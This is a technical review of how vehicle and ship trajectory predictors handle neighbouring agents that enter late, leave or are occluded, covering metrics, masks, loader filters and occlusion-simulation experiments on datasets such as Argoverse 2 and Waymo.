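# Predicting the movement of road vehicles and ships when neighbouring agents enter, leave or are hidden

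## Trajectory prediction and the assumption that every neighbour is visible

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where a moving agent, such as a car, a pedestrian or a ship, will be over the next few seconds or minutes, based on its past movement and that of the agents around it. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because it has to choose a path through space that other road users may soon occupy. The same need arises on the water, over longer timescales. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and many of them work as if every relevant road user or ship had been visible the whole time.

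### From sensors to a planned path

The most common design splits the work between separate modules. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, call it detect-track-predict. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) provide raw measurements. A detector finds the objects in each frame, but it doesn't link a car in one frame to the same car slightly further on a tenth of a second later. The tracker does this by building a track, the sequence of detections that it attributes to one agent. The predictor uses these tracks, often together with a map, to predict future positions. The planner then discards the paths that may end in a collision and chooses among the rest.

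Errors at one stage of this chain affect the stages after it. If the detector misses a van for half a second, the tracker may fill the gap with an estimate, or it may drop the track and start a new one when the van reappears. The estimate often comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method that extrapolates an object's motion and corrects itself at the next measurement. The predictor receives only the tracker's output. Abdel Madjid and colleagues also describe newer networks that learn detection and prediction together, some of them without a tracker, but these rely on the same sensors, whose view a truck can still block.

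Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a receiver can build tracks by grouping reports with the same identity number, without having to recognise ships in images. *Spatial and social situation-aware transformer-based trajectory prediction of autonomous systems* (Donandt and Söffker, 2024) does this with two years of traffic on sections of the Rhine. But a ship whose reports fail to arrive is missing from the record, even in clear weather and at close range.

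Donandt and Söffker distinguish three roles. The target agent is the one whose path the predictor forecasts. The ego vehicle (or ego ship) carries the sensors and uses the forecasts to plan. A neighbour, or "surrounding agent" in their paper, is any other agent near the target that may influence it. For an automated car waiting at a roundabout, the target could be a taxi already going round, and the neighbours are whatever might make the taxi brake. The taxi driver may see and react to a cyclist whom the automated car cannot see. That cyclist counts as hidden because visibility is defined by the ego vehicle's view, but still influences the target because the taxi driver can see them.

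A predictor takes positions from a fixed stretch of recent time, called the observation window, and forecasts positions over the prediction horizon. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of driving data, sets the window at 5 seconds and the horizon at 6, with ten positions per second, so a predictor receives 50 positions and outputs 60. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where the baseline models use one second of history to forecast eight. For ships, Donandt and Söffker use a window and a horizon of four and a half or five minutes each, with one position every 30 to 90 seconds. Whether a neighbour appears late therefore depends on the length of the window. One that appeared two seconds ago is missing from 60% of the Argoverse 2 window but is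 present throughout Waymo's.

Many predictors output several paths, each with a probability, because an agent could take more than one. For example, a car in a lane that allows both going straight and turning left may do either, and an average of the two paths would be wrong in both cases.

### Error measures

Researchers usually score a predictor against what the agent went on to do in a recording. Write $y_t$ for the true position at future step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted one, and $T$ for the number of steps in the horizon. The average and final displacement errors are

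$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert$$

where the double bars mean straight-line distance. For a predictor with $K$ paths, the score keeps only the best:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_t-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_T-y_T\rVert$$

The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends too far from the truth. With Argoverse 2's limit of 2 m and $N$ cases,

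$$\mathrm{MR}_K=\frac{\text{number of cases with } \mathrm{minFDE}_K>2\text{ m}}{N}$$

Suppose a predictor gives two possible paths for a car over three time steps. Path A is off by 1, 2 and 3 m, and path B by 2.5, 2.5 and 1.9 m. Path A has an ADE of 2.0 m and an FDE of 3.0 m, while path B has an ADE of 2.3 m and an FDE of 1.9 m. The minADE₂ is therefore 2.0 m, from path A, and the minFDE₂ is 1.9 m, from path B. The case counts as a hit, but it would be a miss with path A alone.

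Papers calculate these metrics differently enough to affect comparisons between them. *RESET* (2023), which predicts how one vehicle responds to another's motion, first picks the path with the best endpoint and then reports that path's average error. Under this method, the minADE₂ above would be 2.3 m. Waymo's benchmark replaces the 2 m circle with a rectangle. According to *The WayHome* (2023), the rectangle is twice as long in the direction of travel as it is wide, and it shrinks by up to half depending on the target's speed.

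The number of paths matters even more. Wilson and colleagues tested a baseline called WIMP on Argoverse 2. Its final error fell from 7.71 m with one path to 2.90 m with the best of six, and its miss rate halved from 0.84 to 0.42. Some of that improvement is real, since six paths can cover both the left turn and the straight road. But the best path can be identified only after the outcome is known, and a planner has to decide before then. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE keeps improving as a model adds paths, even if it ranks them badly.

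These measures have a more basic limit in scenes with hidden agents. They all average over agents that the predictor was asked to forecast, so a pedestrian whom the detector never found adds nothing to the error. Abdel Madjid and colleagues instead use "miss rate" for the share of agents that the whole perception and prediction chain overlooks, which would count the pedestrian, unlike the usual miss rate.

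### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step $t$ it computes $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new input, for example a position, and $f$ is the same learned function at every step. The final hidden state summarises the whole track. The usual variant, long short-term memory (LSTM), adds learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step, which helps the network retain information about early positions. Many predictors run an LSTM over each neighbour's track and pass on only the final hidden state. Donandt and Söffker object that the rest of the network must then infer from the state at that one step how neighbour and target affected each other over the whole window. If a track is incomplete, the designer must also choose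 what to feed in for the steps at which the neighbour was not observed, because the network takes an input at every step.

Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes afresh for each scene. A query vector $q$ represents whatever needs information, say the target at the present moment. Each neighbour $i$ supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, two vectors that the network derives from that neighbour's data. The better the key matches the query, the larger the weight:

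$$w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The formula for $w_i$, the softmax, makes all weights positive and sum to one. Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention accepts any number of neighbours, and a designer can exclude one by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. If the first neighbour is excluded, the other two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Attention can also be applied over time, with the steps of one track in place of the neighbours. Transformers are networks built mainly from attention layers. To exclude the right neighbours or time steps, the network needs a record of which ones are missing.

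### Where the criticism comes from

Donandt and Söffker question the assumption that surrounding agents are "fully and continuously observable", because these agents "might enter the considered scene later, re-enter, or disappear from it". They cite three vehicle predictors published between 2021 and 2023 and add that an earlier review had already highlighted the problem.

Donandt and Söffker are only partly right to credit the criticism of this assumption to a 2020 review by Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*. The review does object to predictors that treat the states of surrounding vehicles as always observable, but only because other vehicles block the sensors' view, the sensors' range is limited and their measurements contain noise. Donandt and Söffker added late entry and re-entry themselves. The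 difference matters in practice because traffic crosses the edge of any recorded area. A camera on a drone removes most occlusion, the blocking of a view by another object, but it can't show the earlier movement of a car that drove into the filmed area two seconds ago.

Later papers have repeated the complaint, though they focus on different kinds of missing information. Lange, Li and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Scene Informer*, write that trajectory prediction typically assumes full observability, meaning access to the true state of the scene, including hidden agents. *A Review of Deep Learning-Based Vehicle Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* lists missing tracks among the obstacles to practical use. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, object that most methods assume a clean and consistent past. Chang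 and Kim (2026), in *Robust vessel trajectory prediction under long missing gaps*, are concerned with missing history for the forecast ship itself. The complaint is therefore still current at the end of 2026, but it rests on general remarks and a few citations, not on a count of how many methods make the assumption. Only examining how a particular predictor works can establish whether an agent that appears late disrupts it.

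An Argoverse 2 scenario lasts 11 seconds and contains 73 tracks on average, but the average track lasts 5.16 seconds, less than half the scenario. Wilson and colleagues chose the agents that the benchmark scores from tracks with no missing step. A model developed on this dataset therefore routinely receives incomplete tracks for neighbouring agents, but is never scored on predicting an agent whose own track is incomplete.

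### Five kinds of incomplete observation

A visibility mask is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each time step. Each entry is one if the agent was observed at that step and zero if it was not. The last column of the table below gives the mask for a window of six steps, with the present at the right.

| Case | On the road | On the water | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late entry | A car turns in from a side street halfway through the window | A barge leaves a harbour and joins the river | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
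| Exit before the present | A cyclist rides behind a parked van and has not come out | A ferry's last report is minutes old | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Gap and return | A passing bus hides a motorcycle for a second | A shore station fails briefly and loses some of a tanker's reports | 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Broken identity | A pedestrian disappears in a crowd and comes out with a new track number | A radar tracker swaps two ships as they pass each other | Split: 1 1 1 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 1 1 1. Swap: two rows of ones |
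| Never seen | A child stands behind a parked truck | A small boat without AIS lies beyond a river bend | No row |

Masks of this sort are common. The Waymo dataset has a "valid" flag for each time step, because sensor range or occlusion can leave an object without a measurement. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prediction from a robot's own camera, uses a mask with a row for each agent and a column for each time step, and the robot's own row is all ones. *ObsBridge* (2026) gives each agent its own mask. Lange and colleagues point out that Waymo's labels come from an offline system that uses later observations to find objects at earlier moments. A flag can therefore mark an object as valid at a time step when a car on the road would have had no measurement of it.

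Late entry, exit and a gap followed by a return each leave a recognisable pattern of zeros in the mask, but the mask does not show why a neighbour is missing. A car that has turned into a side street and a cyclist who is still behind the van both produce 1 1 1 1 0 0, but only the cyclist may be about to cross the target's path. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the map and the shape of the blocked area.

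A mask also does not show how reliable each entry is. Chang and Kim fill the gaps in ship tracks with estimated positions (imputation) and mark real reports with one and estimates with zero. They note that this marker treats all estimates alike, although an estimate in the middle of a long gap deserves less trust than one next to a real report.

The mask is misleading when the tracker confuses identities. If the tracker splits one pedestrian into two tracks, the table shows one person leaving and another arriving. If it swaps the identities of two ships, both rows look complete, but the positions in each jump from one ship to the other. Da Silva Martins and colleagues list identity switches among the faults of real trackers, but recovering from a completed switch is outside the scope of their method.

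Unlike an agent that has gone out of sight, an agent that has never been observed has no row, so there is no cell in which to write a zero. *Don't double it* (2026) shows a scene with two hidden vehicles, one that the ego vehicle had observed before traffic hid it and one that had never been in view. Both models tested failed to infer the second vehicle, which had left no track to extrapolate. This is a single illustration and gives no failure rate. To allow for such agents, a predictor needs the hidden area itself as an input. Lange and colleagues supply it by placing points inside that area and having their network estimate the probability that an agent is at each one.

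## Finding where a predictor depends on complete neighbours

A neighbour with an incomplete track can be left out at four points: when a program selects the data, when the network encodes each track, when training computes the loss, and when the benchmark computes the score. It makes sense to inspect them in that order, because a neighbour discarded at the start can't reveal a weakness in a later step. The code is usually more informative than the paper, since papers tend to describe how complete tracks are handled but not incomplete ones.

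### Data selection

The loader is the program that cuts recordings into windows and passes them to the network. The line to look for is the one that skips a track if it is shorter than the window.

This filter is standard in pedestrian prediction. Chib and Singh (2024), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with Missing Data*, describe ETH and UCY as the field's most popular datasets. Predictors usually receive eight positions from them (3.2 seconds) and forecast the next twelve (4.8 seconds). Long, Bardaro and colleagues, in *A Spatio-temporal Graph Network Allowing Incomplete Trajectory Input for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, write that almost all existing methods run in "filtration mode", which leaves out anyone who was out of view in even one observed frame. Occlusion causes few removals in recordings made from above, but many more in those made at street level. In STCrowd, a dataset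 recorded from a fixed stand, Long and colleagues count 58,721 samples in which the pedestrian is visible now and in at least three of the last eight frames. Filtration mode would drop 15,544 of these samples (26%) because at least one frame is missing.

Sometimes other parts of the code reveal the filter. The scoring script published with *Social GAN* (Gupta and Johnson, 2018), a well-known pedestrian predictor, gives the observed positions to the network without a mask. It then adds up the errors at all future steps and divides by the number of people times the number of steps. This is correct only if everyone in the data has a real position at all 20 steps, past and future, so the loader has to remove anyone who doesn't. It would remove a woman who was in view for the whole observation window but walked out of the picture three seconds later. The network then doesn't see her as a neighbour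 either, although she may have been walking right next to the target. A robot in the street couldn't apply this filter, because it would need to know who is about to leave.

Argoverse 2 filters differently. It sorts tracks into four categories:

- The focal track belongs to the one agent that the single-agent benchmark scores.
- Scored tracks belong to the other agents that count in the multi-agent benchmark.
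- Unscored tracks serve only as context.
- Fragments are short or low-quality tracks, some with only a few observations.

Chib and Singh list Argoverse 2 among datasets that contain only complete coordinates. That may be true of the agents it scores, but some neighbours have only track fragments. A loader that keeps only focal and scored tracks introduces an assumption of full observability that the dataset doesn't require.

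Whoever writes the loader for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset decides how to handle its validity flags. One loader may drop every neighbour with an invalid step, while another passes the flags to the network, so two papers can report results on "Waymo" with different neighbours in the same scene. Tracing the flags through the code shows whether they reach the network or only the loss.

Interpolation can also hide missing steps. Donandt and Söffker fill gaps of less than two minutes in ship tracks with a smooth curve before cutting the tracks into windows. If a gap spans the present moment, the curve depends on a report that a ship's computer would not have received yet, so the network gets a complete track and a little information from the future.

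### Encoding: convolutional social pooling

Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, forecast cars on a freeway five seconds ahead from three seconds of history. Later models have reused their way of encoding neighbours, which works like this:

1. Take the recent positions of every car within 90 feet (27 m) ahead of or behind the target, in its own lane and the lanes on either side.
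2. Run the same LSTM over each of these tracks and keep only the final hidden state, a list of 64 numbers.
3. Lay a grid over the road around the target, with three columns for the lanes and 13 rows, each about a car's length. Put each neighbour's 64 numbers into the cell where that car is now.
4. Run two convolutional layers and a pooling layer over the grid. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every place, so what the network learns about a car two lengths ahead also helps with a car three lengths ahead.
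5. Combine the result with the target's own hidden state and pass it to a second LSTM, which outputs a range of future positions for each of six manoeuvres.

This model's predictions depend heavily on the neighbours. Its root mean squared error after five seconds was 6.27 m when it used only the target's own track, and 4.37 m when it also used the neighbours' tracks through convolutional social pooling.

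Step 3 drops a neighbour that left early, because it has no current position and so no cell. Suppose a motorcycle rode alongside the target for two and a half seconds and then disappeared behind a lorry. The LSTM could encode that track, but the result has no cell in the grid. The cell next to the target is therefore empty, as it would be on an empty road, and the network may predict a lane change into the motorcycle.

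The grid also drops cars that the sensors detect clearly. A car that overtook the target and is now 40 m ahead is outside the grid, even if its track is complete. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Hasan, Solernou and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the grid with the pooling in *Social GAN*, which has no grid and attaches each neighbour's relative position to its hidden state. That removes the distance limit, but by default Gupta and Johnson's *Social GAN* code also pools only once, after the last observed step, so a neighbour still needs a position at that step.

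A late arrival has a cell but too short a history. Deo and Trivedi don't specify how to handle it. A programmer could leave the cell empty, fill the missing steps with some value, or run the LSTM over the shorter track. An empty cell represents free road, even though a car is visible there. Filling the missing steps with zeros can produce a false movement because, as Long and colleagues point out, a network may treat (0,0) as a place where a pedestrian actually walked. Using the shorter track avoids both errors, but the LSTM's training data needs to include short tracks.

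The code for *Multiple Futures Prediction* (Tang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) unexpectedly represents a neighbour with an incomplete history as a stationary car. Tang and Salakhutdinov built their first version on Deo and Trivedi's program and use the same freeway data, but they replaced the convolutional grid with a form of attention. Their loader requires 16 positions per vehicle, one every 0.2 seconds, which span three seconds. If a neighbour has fewer, the loader returns an empty track but the neighbour stays in the scene. A later function creates an array of zeros for each neighbour and copies the real positions into it, so an empty track leaves the array all zeros. The network then subtracts each neighbour's last position from its whole track, which makes the zeros identical to the track of a car that has been standing still. The current position is also zero, which places this car at the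 origin of the recording's coordinates, wherever the real one is.

Such neighbours are bound to occur near the edge of the filmed road. At 15 m/s, a car 27 m behind the target enters the frame 1.8 seconds after it, so when the target first has its full three seconds of history, the car behind has only 1.2 seconds.

A gap in the middle of a track causes a different error in this code, because the loader counts rows without checking their times. If a car driving at 20 m/s had one second missing from its track, the loader would treat the rows on either side of the gap as consecutive. The car would then appear to move 24 m in a step that should cover 4 m, and the loader would still accept the track as complete.

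One of Deo and Trivedi's experiments tests whether a network can handle arrangements of cars that were absent from its training data. They removed all training cases with a car in an odd-numbered cell of the target's lane, and all test cases with a car in an even-numbered one. An older design, with a fully connected layer in place of the convolutions, did almost as badly as the model without neighbours, while convolutional pooling lost much less accuracy. This doesn't show that convolutional pooling copes with missing neighbours, because every car in the test was still in its correct cell. If a filter empties a cell, the convolutions cannot detect that a car is there.

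### Counting the neighbours that survive

The table applies these rules to an invented scene with five neighbours. Its second column gives each neighbour's visibility mask over ten steps, with the present at the right.

| Neighbour | Window | Complete window and horizon | Complete window | Seen now and in at least three steps | Seen now | Seen at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, stays in view | 1111111111 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
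| Van, turns off two seconds from now | 1111111111 | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Motorcycle, hidden for three steps by a bus | 1110001111 | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Car that has just come out of a side street | 0000000011 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Cyclist, now behind a parked lorry | 1111111000 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| **Neighbours kept** | | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** |
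| **Observed positions kept** | | **10** | **20** | **27** | **29** | **36** |

Gupta and Johnson's scoring script requires the strictest rule. Filtration mode requires a complete window, but Long and colleagues' own method uses the more lenient rule in the next column. A grid of current positions can keep at most the four neighbours visible now. To keep the cyclist, a predictor must encode neighbours separately at each time step.

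The sensors recorded 36 positions in this scene, and the strictest rule keeps ten of them. The neighbours it removes include the car from the side street and the cyclist, either of which could make the target brake.

The table assumes a filter that checks each time step. A filter that counts rows, like Tang and Salakhutdinov's, would accept the motorcycle as complete if its track began at least three steps before the window. The encoder would still have to handle the motorcycle's three blank steps.

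### Training loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Deo and Trivedi use

$$-\log\big(P(Y\mid m,X)\,P(m\mid X)\big)$$

where $X$ stands for the past tracks of the target and its neighbours, $Y$ for the path that the target actually took, and $m$ for the manoeuvre it actually made. The neighbours appear only in $X$. The network can therefore learn to handle an incomplete neighbour only if the training windows contain such neighbours and they change what the target does. If the loader has removed them all, the loss never penalises the network for handling them badly.

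Many programs contain a mask at this stage, which can give the false impression that the network can distinguish real inputs from missing ones. Tang and Salakhutdinov's code records which future steps exist for each vehicle, since some tracks end before the prediction horizon, but has no equivalent for past steps. This mask prevents training from comparing a prediction with a position that doesn't exist, but gives the network no information about which of its inputs are real.

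If the code has no such mask and stores missing positions as zeros, training will push predictions towards the origin. For a target 30 m from the origin, each missing future step would count as an error of about 30 m, far larger than the errors that training is meant to correct.

Masks also differ in what their ones and zeros mean. Chib and Singh, who delete positions from ETH and UCY to simulate missing data, use one for a missing position, whereas Waymo's flags use one for a position that is present. A program that mixes up the two conventions will discard the real positions and keep the blanks, possibly without an error message. Printing the mask for one track with a known gap shows which convention it uses.

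### Scoring

At the last stage, the question is which agents the reported error covers. Long and colleagues trained and tested six existing pedestrian predictors in two ways. In filtration mode they used only complete histories, while in pad mode they also included people with missing frames, which they filled with zeros. Two of the predictors, SGCN and Social-Implicit, had the same minADE₃ of 0.38 m in filtration mode. In pad mode SGCN's error rose to 0.43 m and Social-Implicit's to 0.55 m. Some of the increase could come from the added people being harder to predict, but both methods were tested on the same people, so the gap between them reflects a difference between the methods. The usual score, based on complete histories, would not have shown this difference to someone choosing between the two for a street-level robot.

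The way a script picks the best of several predictions can also depend on who is in the data. Gupta and Johnson's script draws 20 predictions for each scene and keeps the one with the smallest total error over everyone present. If the loader removes one pedestrian, the script may keep a different prediction, which changes the error for everyone else.

The average error on Argoverse 2 does not separate any error caused by incomplete neighbours from error with other causes. Grouping the scored cases by the number of incomplete neighbours nearby would give a first indication of how much error they cause, although busy scenes probably have more incomplete neighbours and are harder to predict anyway.

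### Models that accept a mask but never needed it

Some predictors require complete neighbours because they have no input for a mask, so the loader must drop an incomplete track or fill the gap with invented values. Others accept a mask, but their developers trained and scored them mostly on complete tracks. These are harder to recognise because their architecture appears to handle incomplete tracks.

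Long and colleagues' own predictor, STGN-IT, shows why a good score doesn't settle the matter. It receives a set of flags with each position, recording whether the pedestrian was visible at that step and the one before. They tested it with and without the flags:

| | minADE₃ with flags | minADE₃ without flags |
|---|---|---|
| Complete histories only | 0.30 m | 0.32 m |
| Incomplete histories included | 0.35 m | 0.46 m |

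The flags make almost no difference on complete histories, as expected, because nobody is ever missing. A network trained only on such data can't learn what the other flag values mean, and a test on such data won't reveal the problem. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of neighbours, because the people whose paths the model predicts have missing frames too. But it does show that a mask can help a great deal in use even if it barely improves results on a standard benchmark.

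Two quick tests on a trained model help distinguish these cases. The first replaces the values at a partly hidden neighbour's masked steps with absurd ones, such as a position 1,000 km away. If the forecast for the target changes, the network is using values that the mask should exclude.

The second starts from a scene in which a complete neighbour clearly affects the forecast, such as a car braking just ahead of the target. The tester hides the first few steps of that neighbour's track in the raw data, runs the whole program including the loader, and compares the new forecast with the original and with the forecast for the same scene without the neighbour. If the new forecast is identical to the one without the neighbour, the program is discarding the neighbour. If it is far from both, the missing steps are probably reaching the network as false positions. A forecast close to the original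 is a good sign, but only for that scene and that gap. Measuring the error requires simulating occlusion across a whole dataset.

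## Measuring the error that missing neighbours cause

To measure the error that a missing neighbour causes, researchers need two versions of the same scene, one with the neighbour in the predictor's input and one without. A recording provides only one version, so they start from the most complete recording they can get and delete whatever a sensor in a chosen place could not have detected.

### Hiding agents by line of sight

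Lange and colleagues tested their predictor, Scene Informer, in this way on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and *Don't double it* later repeated the test. The repeat uses one second of history to predict the next four seconds. At every step of the history, the program draws rays from the ego vehicle's sensor across a flat map of the scene. Each ray ends at the first agent it hits, and everything beyond is hidden. The predictor receives no measurements of hidden agents, but the program keeps their true positions for scoring.

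The hidden area widens with distance from the sensor. A van 5 m long, parked side-on 10 m from the sensor, hides a strip 15 m wide at 30 m. A motorcycle crossing that strip at 10 m/s is out of sight for 1.5 seconds, which is longer than the observation window.

The test has a setting called the occlusion level, which is the probability that a nearby agent blocks the view. At 25%, about a quarter of the nearby agents hide what is behind them and the rest are transparent. At 100%, they all block the view. Transparent cars are unrealistic, but the intermediate levels show whether the error grows steadily or jumps. The flat map is also a simplification because it ignores height, so a low sports car hides the lorry behind it as completely as a bus would.

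Some of the scene must be out of view even at the 0% level, because *Don't double it* lists errors for hidden agents there. The difference between 0% and 100% therefore measures how much the error grows from little occlusion to much, and probably understates how much it grows from none.

The test needs labels made afterwards, using later observations. A log of the car's live detections contains nothing in the hidden areas, so there would be no agents there to delete and no true paths to score against. Waymo's offline labels can cover these areas because they also use what the sensors recorded later, such as a cyclist reappearing from behind a lorry.

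Even these labels leave out agents that the recording car never detected. Such agents are missing from both versions of the scene, so the measured error doesn't include their effect.

### Scene Informer's results for visible agents

The errors below cover only agents that are visible at the moment of prediction. Lange and colleagues compared Scene Informer with a standard predictor built on the assumption of full observability:

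| Predictor | Occlusion level | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictor | 0% | 0.26 m | 0.62 m |
| Standard predictor | 100% | 0.60 m | 1.26 m |
| Standard predictor, trained on occluded data | 100% | 0.45 m | 1.04 m |
| Scene Informer | 100% | 0.43 m | 0.99 m |

Occlusion doubles the standard predictor's final error, to 1.26 m. Retraining that predictor on occluded data reduces the error to 1.04 m, and Scene Informer reduces it to 0.99 m. Scene Informer's other changes, including its estimates of where hidden agents may be, therefore account for only 0.05 m of the improvement. For anyone with a working predictor, it makes sense to retrain it on scenes with simulated occlusion before redesigning it.

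More than half of the added error remains. Scene Informer's final error at 100% is 0.37 m above the 0.62 m that the standard predictor reaches at 0%. No training can remove some of this error. For example, if a taxi is about to brake for a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle can't detect, nothing in the input indicates that the taxi will brake.

MatchInformer, the model in *Don't double it*, is more accurate than Scene Informer at every occlusion level, partly because it predicts an agent's heading separately from its motion. Its final error for visible agents rises from 0.54 m at 0% to 0.86 m at 100%, while Scene Informer's rises from 0.62 m to 0.99 m. Both errors rise by about 60%, so MatchInformer is no less sensitive to occlusion in relative terms.

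The test almost certainly shortens the visible agents' own histories as well as hiding their neighbours, so these increases can't be attributed to missing neighbours alone. The program casts rays at every step of the history but classifies agents as visible or hidden by their status at the last step. A car that came out from behind a bus 0.3 seconds before that step counts as visible, although the predictor has only a few positions for it. The results in *Don't double it* don't separate such cars from those with a complete track.

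As the occlusion level rises and more cars block the view, some agents also move from the visible group to the hidden one, so the averages at the 0% and 100% levels cover different agents. If the agents that stay visible are mostly close to the ego vehicle, they may be easier or harder to predict than those that become hidden.

An average over all these scenes includes many in which the occlusion makes no difference, such as when one parked car hides another. On their code page, Lange and colleagues warn that most of the occlusions in the processed dataset may not be of interest, and suggest filtering.

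### How much predictors use their neighbours

A missing neighbour can make a forecast worse only if the predictor would have used it. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found that several well-known predictors hardly used information about neighbours. They tested trained models with every neighbour removed. For Trajectron++, a predictor based on a graph of agents, the average error on the driving dataset nuScenes stayed at 0.49 m. On the pedestrian datasets ETH and UCY, it rose from 0.30 to 0.31 m.

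The same method gave a very different result on basketball. When Makansi and colleagues trained Trajectron++ on player movements from NBA games, removing the other players and the ball raised its final error by 69%. So the architecture could learn interactions, but learning them brought little benefit on the standard datasets. A test of missing neighbours on ETH and UCY could therefore find almost no effect because the predictor ignores neighbours even when they are present.

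To find out which neighbours matter, Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Removing one neighbour at a time can mislead. Suppose two pedestrians block the target's path. The forecast is off by 2 m without them, but by only 1 m with either one or both. Removing one pedestrian changes nothing, so both would appear irrelevant. The Shapley value instead averages a neighbour's effect over all the combinations of other inputs to which it could be added:

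$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(e(S)-e(S\cup\{i\})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a combination without input $i$, and $e(S)$ is the prediction error when the model receives only $S$. With this sign, a positive value means that the input reduces the error on average. Each pedestrian reduces the error by 1 m when added to an empty scene and by 0 m when the other pedestrian is already there, so each gets a value of 0.5 m.

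Makansi and colleagues also added a random agent from another time or place. On the standard datasets, its value was almost the same as that of the most useful real neighbour. They point out that a value near zero can't show that a neighbour has no influence on the target, because the model may have failed to learn that influence.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, removed neighbours that should not matter. Five people watched each 20-second Waymo segment and marked every agent that influenced the ego vehicle's driver. An agent counted as causal if at least one of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. The researchers checked that each model ignored data flagged as invalid, then deleted all the non-causal agents by setting their validity flags to false throughout.

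In this test the ego vehicle is also the target, and its recorded path stays correct because the deleted agents had no influence on it. The average error hardly moved. For MultiPath++, one of the three architectures tested, minADE rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or 5%. But single cases moved in both directions and partly cancelled out, so Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the size of the change without its sign:

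$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\,\big|$$

where $n$ is now the number of cases. This came to 0.141 m for MultiPath++, or 37.5% of the original error, and to between 25% and 38% across all the models. Most cases changed by less than 0.1 m, but a few changed by several metres. The often-quoted range of 25–38% therefore describes how unsettled the forecasts become. It doesn't mean that they get that much worse.

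Deleting causal agents also improved the forecast in 42.7% of cases for MultiPath++. An improvement after hiding an important neighbour therefore doesn't necessarily mean there is a mistake in the code. The recorded driver did react to the deleted agent, but a model can still get closer to the recorded path without that agent, either by luck or because it had been overestimating the reaction.

Both the number of deleted agents and their relevance affect the result. Averaged over the models, the absolute change was 0.145 m when the causal agents were deleted and 0.131 m when all the others were, although there are far more of the others. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant agents as there were causal ones, the change fell to 0.051 m. That figure is a useful baseline. If hiding important neighbours changes the forecasts no more than hiding the same number of irrelevant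 ones, the predictor isn't using the important ones properly.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model reacts to agents that don't matter. It may use parked cars to work out where the road is, even though its input includes the map, or such empty scenes may have been rare in its training. Their training experiments support the second explanation. Dropping each stationary neighbour with a probability of 10% during training reduced the absolute change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m in a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all agents. The error on complete scenes also fell, from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. Dropping neighbours of any kind instead raised the error on complete scenes to 0.948 m.

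### Newer predictors and neighbours that do harm

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, combined both approaches and applied them to newer models. They calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour and then tested every model with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none. The table gives minADE in metres:

| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
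|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, pairs of targets | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing every neighbour raises the error by 6–8% on nuScenes and by 24–28% on Waymo. The earlier finding that predictors mostly ignore their neighbours therefore no longer holds for these models, at least on Waymo. Waymo is also better for testing the effect of missing neighbours, because removing them reduces accuracy more there.

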